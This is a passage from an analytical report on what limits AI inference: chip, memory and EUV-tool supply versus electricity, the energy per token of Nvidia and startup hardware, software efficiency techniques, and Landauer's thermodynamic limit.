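However, none of this singles out energy as the bottleneck. The IEA's slide deck *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) places the bottlenecks on a scale of two to six years, and lists memory and advanced packaging (joining chips and memory into one unit) alongside turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines.

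### The case for memory and chips

In the March 2026 podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel argues that chips will run short first because they have the longest supply chain. Patel founded SemiAnalysis, which sells data on that supply chain, so he has a commercial interest too. He says memory and factory space are the tightest constraints in 2026 and 2027, but by 2028 or 2029 the limit becomes the number of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools, the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon wafers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them in any volume.

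He works this out per gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips. The electricity row below is a separate calculation, assuming a price of $80 per megawatt-hour and machines running at full power all year.

| For one gigawatt of Rubin chips | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced logic wafers (3 nm) | 55,000 | |
| Other logic wafers (5 nm) | 6,000 | |
| Memory wafers (DRAM) | 170,000 | |
| EUV tools, working for a year | 3.5 | $1.2 billion to buy |
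| Whole data centre | | About $50 billion to build |
| Electricity | 8.76 TWh a year | $0.7 billion a year |

A 3 nm wafer passes through an EUV tool about 20 times, so 55,000 wafers need about 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A tool handles roughly 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it can make about 590,000 passes a year. Making 2 million passes in a year therefore takes about three and a half tools.

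The world has 250 to 300 of these tools. ASML makes about 70 a year, and Patel expects it to make 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030. That would bring the total to about 700, enough for 200 GW of new AI chips a year if none of the tools were used to make chips for phones or ordinary computers. He doubts that ASML can make them much faster, because it depends on specialised suppliers, such as the mirror-maker Carl Zeiss, that have not planned for such demand and can't train new staff quickly.

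Two hundred gigawatts a year is still a very high limit. Patel puts current additions at 20 to 30 GW a year, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has spoken of wanting a gigawatt a week by 2030, which is about a quarter of that limit. EUV tools would stop growth only if nothing else stopped it for several years first.

Memory is the more immediate problem. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built almost no new factories for several years. A factory takes about two years to build, so Patel expects no significant new ones until late 2027 or 2028. He estimates that memory accounts for about 30% of the large technology companies' capital spending in 2026.

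Replacing HBM with ordinary memory would not help much. HBM yields only a quarter to a third as many bits per wafer as the ordinary memory it is made from. Switching back would recover those bits but reduce bandwidth by a much larger factor. One stack of the latest HBM delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second through 11 to 13 millimetres of the processor's edge. Ordinary DDR5 memory would deliver 0.06 to 0.13 terabytes a second through the same length of edge, so the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data.

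Patel argues that electricity has many more possible sources. Three companies dominate the market for the most efficient gas turbines, but he counts 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment for data centres. Buyers can also use converted aircraft engines, ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. The US grid keeps about a fifth of its capacity in reserve for a few hours of peak demand each year. Batteries could cover those hours instead, which would free about 200 GW on a grid of roughly a terawatt, although he concedes that the regulation would be difficult.

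Patel considers labour a more serious constraint. OpenAI's 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 workers at its peak. At that rate, building 100 GW at once would take over 400,000 people, about half the number of electricians in the United States. He expects builders to get around this by assembling large sections in factories, mostly in Asia.

This optimism about power is hard to reconcile with the IEA's projection. Patel thinks that generators on or beside the site will supply about half of the new capacity by the end of the decade, and that the various sources together will provide hundreds of gigawatts, whereas the IEA's figure for on-site gas is 15 to 27 GW. The totals also differ widely. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 TWh, so the 20 GW that Patel expects America to add in 2026 could use 175 TWh a year. The IEA expects data centres worldwide to add 465 TWh over five years,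 which is about what Altman's gigawatt a week would add every year.

Real machines don't always run at full power, which narrows the gap somewhat. But if the IEA is right about 2030, the industry will not come close to ASML's limit. For EUV tools to become the limit, as Patel predicts, the world would first have to build far more power for data centres than the IEA expects. His forecast for 2026 and 2027 doesn't require that extra power, and is the more credible part of his case.

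### What operators lacked in 2025 and 2026

Amazon's statements show how quickly the shortage can shift from one resource to another. In October 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that "maybe the bottleneck is power" and that it might later move to chips, according to The Stack. By July 2026 Amazon had raised its 2026 capital spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion because of higher memory costs (Fortune, 2026). On a call that month, Jassy said Amazon was still on track to double its 2025 power capacity by the end of 2027 (Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger*).

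So Amazon was getting its power roughly on schedule, and it was evidently getting its memory too, though at a much higher price. When a scarce part goes to the highest bidder, AI companies pay more for it, and makers of cheap phones and laptops go without. Patel expected phone production to fall sharply for this reason.

Even so, Amazon could not serve all its customers. Jassy expected demand to exceed capacity through 2027 and called the demand already in place for 2028 "striking", according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings*. In a letter to shareholders, Amazon said it added 3.9 GW of power capacity in 2025 and earns money from new capacity as fast as it installs it. So Amazon might have used more power if it could have got it sooner.

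Rental prices for older chips also suggest that AI labs are shorter of chips than of power. Patel estimates that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, yet he has seen labs sign two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour. On SemiAnalysis's figures, an H100 uses more than five times as much energy per token as the newer B200, so a company short of power would be replacing its H100s rather than renting more. Patel also reports that Google can't get enough of its own chips to fill data centres that already have power, so it has had to install many Nvidia chips.

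Other signs are more ambiguous. The four largest spenders invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). But Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion because of delayed "third party capacity deliveries", which could mean buildings, power or machines. In March, Patel had mentioned data-centre delays at Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the smaller provider Nebius.

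Rani Borkar, who runs hardware for Microsoft's cloud, objects to looking for a single bottleneck. Memory is usually treated as a supply problem, she said in September, but "in reality, it is a system problem". According to *Memory efficiency becomes AI's constraint* (Peddie, 2026), adding processors can expose a memory shortage, and adding memory can move the problem to networking, power or cooling. This is a fair description of a company that buys everything at once and keeps its inputs roughly in balance. It also means that the binding constraint may differ between sites. For the industry as a whole, the IEA expects the HBM shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

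### What the price of electricity can and cannot show

Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI computing rents for about $10 billion a year, and his interviewer puts it at $10–13 billion. At $80 per megawatt-hour, the machines' electricity costs $0.7 billion a year, or 5–7% of the rent. Adding a quarter for cooling and losses raises that to as much as 9%. Patel also says that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of an H100 from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour, which implies that electricity is now about 7% of the cost. Elsewhere in the interview he puts energy at 10–15%, and thinks it might reach 30% if chips became much cheaper.

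By this measure, a thousandfold cut in energy per token is worth little. For the same output as a one-gigawatt data centre produces today, a tenfold cut would save $630 million a year in electricity. A thousandfold cut would save only about $70 million more, which is less than 1% of the rent. An operator that could buy all the power it wanted would accept a much less efficient chip if it were slightly cheaper.

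But a low price does not prove that an input is plentiful. A company with a gigawatt of chips and no power for them would lose over $800 million in rent each month. Before other running costs, it would gain from running the chips at almost any electricity price below $1,100 per megawatt-hour, which is 14 times the assumed price. Yet a higher offer often wouldn't get it power sooner, because utilities connect customers in order and transmission lines take years to build. In these circumstances, the average price of electricity is a poor measure of what an extra megawatt is worth.

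Patel's own argument depends on the same logic. He expects EUV tools to limit the whole industry, even though the tools behind a gigawatt cost $1.2 billion, or 2.4% of the data centre's cost. Whether he or Rao is right depends on how quickly suppliers increase output when buyers offer more money, so the price test can't settle their disagreement.

Patel has the better argument for the United States, because paying more can get a buyer extra generating equipment but not another EUV tool this year. A buyer can pay $3,500 per kilowatt for generating equipment, more than twice the usual $1,500, and still have a profitable data centre. Even with 70% spare capacity, the top of the IEA's range, the generators would cost about $6 billion, compared with $50 billion for everything else.

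Lead times are a weaker part of his case. He says a data centre takes less than a year to build and a chip factory two to three. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* gives two to three years for the data centre and longer for the energy system around it. If the IEA is right, power supply and chip factories respond to demand at similar speeds, and there is no general rule for which will be late.

Whether energy or chips limit inference first also depends on location. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that electricity consumption will grow by 5.5% in China in 2026 and by close to 2% in the United States. China is used to expanding its electricity supply quickly, but its chipmakers can't buy EUV tools, and Patel doubts that they will be mass-producing their own by 2030. Chips are therefore likely to limit inference there.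 Britain can import chips but may be unable to connect them to the grid. The United States has the best access to chips, but its grid is slow to expand, so the limit there can vary between chips and energy by year and state. Rao's claim is easiest to defend for places like Britain.

### Tokens per joule and tokens per wafer

Tokens per joule is the measure to maximise when power is scarce, and tokens per wafer, including memory wafers, when chips are scarce. Designers can improve one at the expense of the other.

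One of Patel's examples shows this with existing technology. Today's AI chips use about one watt per square millimetre of silicon. With better cooling, manufacturers could raise that to two watts, but this might yield only 20% more tokens from each wafer, so each token would take 67% more energy. Patel regards this trade as a huge win, and he is right when chips are scarce.

The next table compares that change with two imaginary low-energy chips. Today's chip is 1 in every column.

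| Design | Tokens per wafer | Energy per token | Output with a fixed supply of wafers | Output with a fixed supply of power | Wafers needed to use all the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's chip | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Today's chip at twice the power | 1.2 | 1.67 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Low-energy chip, equal output per wafer | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Low-energy chip, half the output per wafer | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 20 |

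The last chip is ten times as energy-efficient as today's, but a company with a fixed allocation of wafers would halve its output by switching to it. Even a company limited by power would need 20 times as many wafers to get the tenfold gain in output. With a thousandfold cut in energy per token, wafer supply would become the limit much sooner, because raising output a thousandfold takes a thousand times as many wafers unless tokens per wafer also rise. Google's goal of a thousandfold rise in serving capacity therefore depends on chip output at least as much as on energy.

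Some designs avoid this trade-off by using a different supply. A chip that needs no HBM would free up the largest group of wafers in Patel's list. One that worked well without EUV could be made in older factories, and would add to the world's output even if each of its wafers yielded less. Patel is sceptical of using older factories for conventional chips, because modern systems gain so much from fast links within and between chips. He says that at 100 tokens a second per user, Nvidia's Blackwell chips perform about 20 times better than the H100, although both come from the same generation of factory. A new kind of hardware made in older factories would have to close a gap of that size through design alone.

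Energy per token and output per wafer often improve together, though. A design that moves less data can improve both. Similarly, *Position* argues that two software changes, compressing the KV cache and storing weights in fewer bits, can each raise both of its ceilings. Developers of new hardware who report only joules per token omit output per wafer, which buyers also need to know.

### Growing demand and cheaper tokens

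Today's inference needs less power than the public debate suggests. *Position* cites reports that China was processing about 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026. That would take an average of about 0.5 GW at 0.33 J per token, the lower of the B200 figures for DeepSeek R1, or 3 GW at the H100's 1.85 J. The growth is more alarming than the current level, because the daily total had risen about a thousandfold since early 2024. Another thousandfold rise at 0.33 J per token would need over 500 GW, several times what the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030.

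People are also giving AI more demanding tasks. The IEA calculates that answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI query would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. But generating video, reasoning at length or working as an agent can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request. If every search became such a task, the total would be between several hundred and 4,000 TWh a year.

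Suppose an agent doing office work processes 10 million tokens in a working day, most of them from its own stored history. That would take between 0.07 and 1 kilowatt-hour at the 0.026 to 0.35 J per token that SemiAnalysis reports for coding agents on the GB300, depending on speed. A billion such agents, working 250 days a year, would use roughly 20 to 240 TWh, which is a lot of electricity but not an impossible amount. If each used 100 million tokens a day, the upper figure would be 2,400 TWh, and energy would be a serious obstacle. Nobody has good data on how many tokens useful work will take.

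The IEA reports that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. This is the usual evidence for a rebound effect, in which people use so much more of something as it becomes more efficient that total consumption rises. The economist William Stanley Jevons described the same pattern for coal in 1865. On this view, hardware that cuts energy per token a hundredfold would not reduce AI's electricity use, and might increase it.

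The objection is sound for general progress in AI, which has made tokens cheaper in every respect and made models useful for more things. It is much weaker for a saving in energy alone. If electricity is 7% of the price of a token, halving the energy lowers the price by 3.5%. For total energy use to stay the same, that discount would have to double the number of tokens people buy. This would require a price elasticity of about 19, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises sales by about 19%, and few goods, if any, have demand that elastic.

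The calculation changes where power is the binding constraint. A company that has idle chips and already draws all the power its grid connection allows will use every megawatt it saves to run more chips, so its electricity use won't fall until all its chips are running. Rao wants this complete rebound, since his aim is to produce more AI from the same power. Someone who wants data centres to use less electricity would have to hope that chips stay scarce, or ask governments to limit the power directly.

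## How far can ordinary digital chips and better software go?

Any new kind of hardware will compete with the digital systems on sale when it arrives, which are improving quickly. On large models, Nvidia's newest chips probably use less than a tenth of the H100's energy per token. Changes to models and serving software could cut the energy per answer by another factor of five to ten, though partly by producing fewer tokens or using a smaller model.

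### What is still to be gained

Oviedo and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft, first estimated what a query takes today:

energy per query = overhead × server power × output tokens ÷ tokens per second.

They ran this formula on 10,000 random combinations of plausible values. The server usually holds eight H100s and draws around 70% of its 10.2-kilowatt maximum. Cooling and power delivery mostly multiply the server's energy use by 1.05 to 1.40, and the median answer has 300 tokens. The speeds come from Nvidia's benchmarks of fully loaded servers. For models with more than 200 billion weights, the median result was 0.31 watt-hours (Wh) per answer, and half of the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60. The median works out to about 3.7 J per output token, including cooling and power delivery.

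OpenAI's figure for an average ChatGPT query (0.34 Wh) and Google's for Gemini (0.24 Wh) are close to this. Several widely quoted numbers are 4 to 20 times too high for large services, because they are based on running models without batching or software built for serving. The public benchmark AI Energy Score measured the equivalent of 1.01 Wh for a model with 70 billion weights, for which Oviedo and colleagues estimate 0.09 Wh.

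A long reasoning answer, with a median of 5,000 tokens, takes 3.91 Wh, 13 times as much as an ordinary one. Its energy per token is lower, at 2.8 J, but this is probably an artefact of the method. The benchmarks stop at 4,000 output tokens, and the researchers assume that servers keep the same speed beyond that, although growing KV caches slow them down. Chung and colleagues measured twice as much energy per token for reasoning as for conversation, so 3.91 Wh is more likely too low than too high. Even on this estimate, a service with a billion queries a day would use 1.7 gigawatt-hours a day instead of 0.7 if a tenth of its queries became long ones. Conservative efficiency gains would bring that down to 0.8 gigawatt-hours.

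The researchers then collected published results for improvements that operators have already begun to adopt, or soon could.

| Where the saving comes from | Range of published gains | Median query with this change alone | Share of the 8-fold case | Share of the 20-fold case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.5 to 10 times | 0.08 Wh | 2.5 | 4 |
| Serving software | 1.5 to 5 times | 0.11 Wh | 2 | 2.5 |
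| Chips and data centre | 1.5 to 2.5 times | 0.16 Wh | 1.5 | 2 |

Multiplying the last two columns gives gains of about 8 and 20 times. Nobody has measured the whole combination, and the underlying results have different baselines, so the range is an informed guess. It also applies to energy per query rather than per token. Letting a model choose how long to reason can remove up to 40% of its tokens, and switching reasoning off for easy questions can save a factor of five or more, but neither changes the energy used for each remaining token. Since the baseline is the H100, operators with newer chips already have the hardware part of the gain.

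Google reported a 33-fold fall in energy per prompt over a year, which shows that gains of this size are possible in practice. Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft cite this result in support of their own range. Much of the fall probably came from distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Citing the same Google report, they credit distillation with cutting energy by a factor of 5 to 10. That would leave a factor of 3 to 7 for everything else, including newer chips, and the operator of a large fleet can't replace most of its chips in a year.

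The 33-fold fall implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh a year earlier. This is nearly three times the old ChatGPT estimate of 2.9 Wh, which Oviedo and colleagues classify as too high. Google's early service must have been very wasteful by current standards, and a company can remove that waste only once. Without token counts, we also cannot tell how much of the fall was in energy per token.

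### From Hopper to Blackwell to Rubin

Nvidia's recent chip generations are Hopper (the H100 and H200), Blackwell (the B200, GB200 and GB300) and Rubin, which is now in full production. Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* claims that the GB300 delivers up to 50 times as many tokens per megawatt as Hopper on DeepSeek R1. The company also claims a millionfold gain over six generations, which would mean an average factor of 16 from each generation to the next.

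Such "up to" figures can be accurate but a poor guide to typical gains. In 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Blackwell would deliver up to 30 times the H100's inference performance, and SemiAnalysis found that it exceeded this. But the B200's gains over the H100 are much smaller at common speeds, as the table below shows.

The size of the gain depends mostly on the speed per user chosen for the comparison. A chip's output per megawatt drops sharply near its top speed per user, so any faster chip looks far better at that point.

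Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) examined one such claim for SemiAnalysis in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*. The cloud provider CoreWeave had announced that a Rubin rack produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell. This was true at about 150 tokens a second per user, compared with a GB200 running software from 2025. Compared with a GB300 running current software, the gain was about twofold up to 100 tokens a second and rose to roughly fourfold around 200, then started to narrow. It reached 5.4-fold at 300, but only because the GB300 was at the very end of its range. CoreWeave took the Rubin measurements on a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not verified them.

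Nvidia's later *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports a larger gain, 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt on recorded coding-agent sessions. Nvidia's technical account gives the speed as 160 tokens a second per user. Rubin's larger memory should help with agents' long histories. But in SemiAnalysis's tests of coding agents on this model, the GB300's energy per token rose thirteenfold between 103 and 234 tokens a second per user, so a modest change in the chosen speed could greatly change the ratio. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed Nvidia's result when Nvidia published it.

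| Comparison | Workload | Source of the figure | Speed | Gain in tokens per unit of energy or power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 over H100 | Many language models | Chung and colleagues | Equal delay between tokens | 1.5 times (median) |
| B200 over H100 | DeepSeek R1 | SemiAnalysis | 45 to 97 tokens/s per user | 5.6 to 7.4 times |
| GB300 over Hopper | DeepSeek R1 | Nvidia, using SemiAnalysis data | Best point | Up to 50 times |
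| GB300 over H200 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, agents | Nvidia | Best point | Up to 15 times |
| GB300 over H200 | Kimi K3, agents | Nvidia | Best point | Up to 80 times |
| Rubin over GB300 | DeepSeek R1 | Ibarra and colleagues, using CoreWeave data | Up to 100 tokens/s per user | About 2 times |
| Rubin over GB300 | DeepSeek R1 | Ibarra and colleagues, using CoreWeave data | About 200 tokens/s per user | About 4 times |
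| Rubin over GB300 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, agents | Nvidia | 160 tokens/s per user | Up to 30 times |

OpenAI's first chip of its own, a conventional digital design called Jalapeño, is the clearest example of this effect. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that it produced 1.7 times as many tokens per watt as the GB300 on DeepSeek R1 when both ran at their most efficient speeds. At 169 tokens a second per user, the GB300's top speed in that comparison, Jalapeño produced 104 times as many tokens per watt. Between those two points, the GB300's energy per token rose from 0.085 to 8.5 joules, while Jalapeño's rose only from 0.051 to 0.082. These figures count both input and output tokens and are based on the chips' rated power.

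The 104-fold gain would be much smaller against a better baseline. OpenAI apparently ran both chips without speculative decoding, which produces several tokens per step. In SemiAnalysis's July tests, the GB300 reached 300 tokens a second per user on the same model, so 169 is far below its limit. Using rated power, on the other hand, might understate the gain. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts but never sustained more than 550 in these tests, and OpenAI gives no measured power for the GB300.

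Multiplying the B200's gain over the H100 by Rubin's twofold gain over the GB300 gives a total gain of 11 to 15 times on DeepSeek R1, at speeds up to about 100 tokens a second. The true figure is probably higher, since the GB300 is itself more efficient than the B200. The H100 and Rubin are about four years apart, so the gain is at least 1.8 to 2 times a year, well above the 1.4 times that the US Department of Energy is aiming for. A startup that promises a hundredfold gain over the H100 is therefore promising less than tenfold over Rubin.

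Software can also improve the baseline without new chips. TileRT, an open-source program, compiles a whole decode step into one continuous program, so GPUs don't sit idle between small programs. SemiAnalysis reports that a single B200 server running TileRT reached 500 tokens a second per user on a model with 744 billion weights, about three times as fast as a GB300 rack running ordinary software.

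### How the main techniques save energy, and where they stop

Reading a weight stored in 4 bits takes half as much energy as reading one stored in 8. Arithmetic also takes less energy with fewer bits, because the energy a multiplier uses grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. In results that Oviedo and colleagues collected, inference on an H100 runs 1.4 to 2.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

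Rubin can store model weights in about 3 bits each. Ibarra and colleagues explain that it stores each weight as a 3-bit index into a table of eight values, with one table for each block of 512 weights. The table adds 64 bits per block, so each weight takes 3 + 64/512 = 3.125 bits. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would therefore take 1,094 gigabytes, compared with about 1,490 in a common 4-bit format. The chip looks up each value and then multiplies in 8 bits, so the format reduces memory traffic but not arithmetic.

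Weights have few bits left to remove, and each reduction risks making the model less accurate. The saving also depends on how much of the energy goes into reading weights. In the earlier worked example (70 billion weights, a batch of 64 and 32,768 tokens of context), cutting each weight from 4.25 bits to 3.125 would save only about 2% of the total energy.

**Mixture-of-experts models.** DeepSeek R1 has 256 experts in each of its 58 expert layers and uses 8 of them for each token. In those layers it does a thirty-second of the arithmetic that using every expert would take. For one user, it also reads only a thirty-second of the expert weights. But if *B* users pick experts independently and at random, the share of experts that at least one of them needs is

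1 − (1 − 8/256)^*B*.

At each step, the chips read 3% of the experts with one user, 22% with eight and 87% with 64. With 64 users they read nearly the whole model, but each expert handles only two tokens on average. To spread each read over as many tokens as an ordinary model does, the operator needs a batch 32 times as large, so a company with few users benefits much less from such models than a big service does.

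**Smaller KV caches.** Model designers can shrink the cache by storing its entries in fewer bits, compressing them, or having some layers attend only to recent tokens. In the same worked example, a cache a quarter of the size would cut energy per token from 0.28 to 0.15 J. The same memory could then hold four times as many conversations, which would spread the energy of reading the weights over more tokens and lower the total to 0.12 J per token. Arithmetic would then use most of the energy, so shrinking the cache further would save little. Smaller caches also save little in short conversations, and a model that discards too much of its context will miss things in it.

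**Speculative decoding.** A small, cheap model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, much as it would process a prompt. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects and supplies the next token itself. If each of *k* guesses is right with probability *p*, a pass yields on average

(1 − *p*^(*k*+1)) ÷ (1 − *p*) tokens.

With three guesses and *p* = 0.8, the large model produces 2.95 tokens on average each time it reads the weights and the cache. It does the arithmetic for four tokens, though, so arithmetic per useful token rises by 36%. The next table applies these numbers to the worked example and leaves out the small model's energy.

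| | Without | With | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user, 2,048 tokens of context | 2.32 J | 0.86 J | 63% less |
| Batch size 64, 32,768 tokens | 0.28 J | 0.17 J | 40% less |
| Batch size 64, 2,048 tokens | 0.116 J | 0.111 J | 4% less |
| Batch size 256, 2,048 tokens | 0.089 J | 0.101 J | 13% more |

Speculative decoding does extra arithmetic to reduce memory traffic, so it saves the most energy when memory traffic uses most of the energy. It would waste energy in a busy service with short conversations, so the twofold to threefold speed-ups that Oviedo and colleagues cite do not imply energy savings for every service.

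Operators can run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, which has raised throughput by a factor of 1.4 to 2.3 in published tests. When the two phases share a chip, one user's long prompt can interrupt other users' answers, and no single batch size or clock speed suits both phases.

The prefill chips must then send the KV cache to the decode chips. Sending the worked example's 5.37-gigabyte cache at 64 pJ per byte takes 0.34 J, about as much as producing one or two tokens, so the energy hardly matters. The delay matters more if the link is slow. The split of chips between prefill and decode also has to match the traffic, or some chips will sit idle while still drawing power.

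### New circuits in the same architecture

Some startups keep the usual arrangement of processor and memory but change how the circuits do arithmetic. Etched lowers the voltage. To switch a circuit on, the chip has to charge its wires and transistors, and each charge draws an energy of

*E* = *C* × *V*²

from the supply, where *C* is the capacitance (how much charge the circuit holds per volt) and *V* is the voltage. Half the voltage therefore means a quarter of the energy. Transistors switch more slowly at low voltage, so a designer needs more of them to do the same work per second, and below a certain voltage they stop working reliably.

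Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) states that its arithmetic blocks run at under half the voltage of most AI chips. If the capacitance is similar, each operation should take less than a quarter of the usual energy. The company mainly presents this as a way to fit more arithmetic on a chip without overheating it. It says other chips often sustain less than half their peak speed because of heat, while its own can run very large models at over 80% of theirs.

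Etched has working chips. *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Etched's first customer, the trading firm Jane Street, installed a rack in July 2026, and that the company runs its own 2-megawatt test cluster. Etched claims leading power efficiency in early customer tests, but it has not published a figure for energy per token or disclosed how its low-voltage blocks work. In the worked example with 64 users, arithmetic takes a quarter of the energy, so cutting arithmetic energy fourfold would reduce the total by a factor of only 1.2. In prefill, where arithmetic takes most of the energy, the gain could be much closer to four.

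Tensordyne stores numbers as logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition. For example, 8 × 16 is 2³ × 2⁴, and adding the exponents gives 2⁷, or 128. Adders are much smaller than multipliers and use far less energy. But a matrix multiplication also has to add up the products, which is hard to do with logarithms, so the chip has to convert each product back to an ordinary number first. Tensordyne says that some larger companies gave up on the idea because these conversions cancelled out the savings from the simpler multiplication.

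Tensordyne's solution starts from an old shortcut, the Mitchell approximation, which treats log₂(1 + *x*) as *x*. The conversion then takes almost no computation, but is inexact. To multiply 3 by 5, the chip writes 3 as 2 × 1.5 and 5 as 4 × 1.25, which gives approximate logarithms of 1.5 and 2.25. Their sum is 3.75, which converts back to 8 × 1.75 = 14 instead of 15. Tensordyne adds a correction that takes little computation and that it says brings the error below 0.08%. The company claims that arithmetic then takes a third of the chip area and a fifth of the power.

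Tensordyne states in its notes that the performance figures for its new chip, Napier, come from modelling and that it will check them once it has the silicon. Napier is in production at the chipmaker TSMC, according to SiliconANGLE's *logarithmic math accelerates enterprise AI inference* (2026). An earlier 7-nanometre chip used the uncorrected method, and the company had to train small models to tolerate the errors.

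Tensordyne also overstates how much arithmetic matters. It cites Google's finding that AI chips use 58% of a prompt's energy, but that share includes memory, data movement and idle power. A fivefold saving on arithmetic alone would cut the energy used in the worked example by a factor of 1.25.

Napier's specifications suggest a somewhat larger gain for decode. A full rack of 288 chips is supposed to draw less than 120 kilowatts and read about 1,350 terabytes a second from HBM, which works out to at most 89 pJ per byte for the whole rack. An H100 at full power and full memory speed uses about 206 pJ per byte for the chip alone. If Napier meets its specifications, it should be at least 2.3 times as efficient as the H100 when memory is the limit, but Blackwell and Rubin may already match that gain.

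### Why cheaper tokens need not use less energy

Falling token prices are weak evidence of falling energy use. Electricity makes up only about 7% of the cost of running an H100, so a company that halves its prices must be saving mostly on something else or accepting a lower profit.

A new chip can change the price of a token and the energy it uses by different amounts. Nvidia claims that the GB300 has up to 50 times the output per megawatt of Hopper but only 35 times lower cost per token, and that Rubin has 30 times the output per megawatt of the GB300 and 35 times lower cost per token. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a Rubin chip costs $3.57 an hour to own and run, against $2.36 for a GB300, so a twofold gain in output per megawatt becomes a smaller gain in cost. Suppliers can also charge more for fast tokens, and the rent for an H100 can rise or fall with demand while its energy use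 stays the same.

A falling price for a given quality of answer is even harder to interpret, because it often means that a smaller model has become good enough. This saves energy, but the saving doesn't come from better chips.

### What would carry over to new hardware

Distillation, shorter reasoning and routing easy questions to small models would save energy on almost any machine that can run the models, so they leave the energy ratio between old and new hardware roughly unchanged. Techniques that reduce memory traffic could narrow the gap, because most non-von Neumann designs are meant to remove that same traffic.

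The table shows the effect for the hypothetical device from the worked example, which uses no energy to read the weights or do the arithmetic. It again assumes 32,768 tokens of context and HBM at 32 pJ per byte.

| Change | Device's gain, one user | Device's gain, batch size 64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 times | 1.6 times |
| Conventional chip stores weights in 4 bits | 7.9 times | 1.5 times |
| Conventional chip uses speculative decoding, the device does not | 5.3 times | None |
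| Both use a KV cache a quarter of the size | 55 times | 3.4 times |

Developers of such hardware therefore have more reason than anyone else to want smaller caches, because the cache is the part their device does not improve. They also need to support speculative decoding. If the device could check several guessed tokens each time it read the cache, its gain for one user would return to about 16 times.

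Mixture-of-experts models are awkward for machines that keep every weight beside its own arithmetic circuits, because the machine needs circuits for all the experts but any one token leaves most of those circuits idle. Separating prefill from decode, however, makes new hardware easier to adopt. A device that is good only at decode can take over that phase while GPUs continue to process the prompts, if the link between them is fast enough to transfer the cache.

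## How much room do the laws of physics leave?

The laws of physics allow energy per token to fall far more than a thousandfold, but ordinary digital chips can't come close to the ultimate limit. The best-documented estimate is that their arithmetic could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100's, not counting the energy used to fetch data from memory.

### The least energy needed to erase a bit

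In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

*E* = *k* × *T* × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This minimum follows from the second law of thermodynamics. The bit could be in either of two states before the erasure but only one afterwards, so the memory has become more orderly. Its surroundings must become less orderly by at least as much, which they do by absorbing heat.

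Computers erase bits constantly, even when nobody deletes anything. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, and once the circuit overwrites them, there is no way to tell which pair it was. Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy use for a calculation that keeps enough information to run backwards.

### Why estimates of the remaining room differ so much

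Published estimates of the gap between today's chips and Landauer's limit vary enormously. Fanatical Futurist's *Reversible computing breakthroughs could reduce AI energy consumption x4000 fold* (2025) puts it at more than a thousandfold. The research organisation Forethought estimates a factor of about 3 million in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). Lightspeed, the venture capital firm that led Unconventional AI's funding round, gives a factor of ten billion in *Investing In Unconventional AI* (2025). Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov calculate a factor of 5 × 10¹⁹ in *Photons = Tokens* (2026).

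These figures are for different things. The thousandfold figure is for erasing a single bit. Forethought considers a whole arithmetic operation at 8-bit precision, which takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it loses 8 bits, or about 10 with intermediate steps. Litowitz and colleagues consider a whole token. They compare the energy needed to erase only the 12 or so bits of information in the token itself with the 1.8 J they assume a token takes today.

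The same machine can produce nearly all of these ratios. The next table uses the earlier worked example, in which a model with 70 billion weights serves 64 long conversations, using 0.28 J and 140 billion operations per token.

| What is compared | Energy today | Bits erased | Landauer's minimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One efficient logic gate, switching once | 10⁻¹⁶ J | 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 35,000 |
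| One arithmetic operation | 5 × 10⁻¹³ J | 10 | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 17 million |
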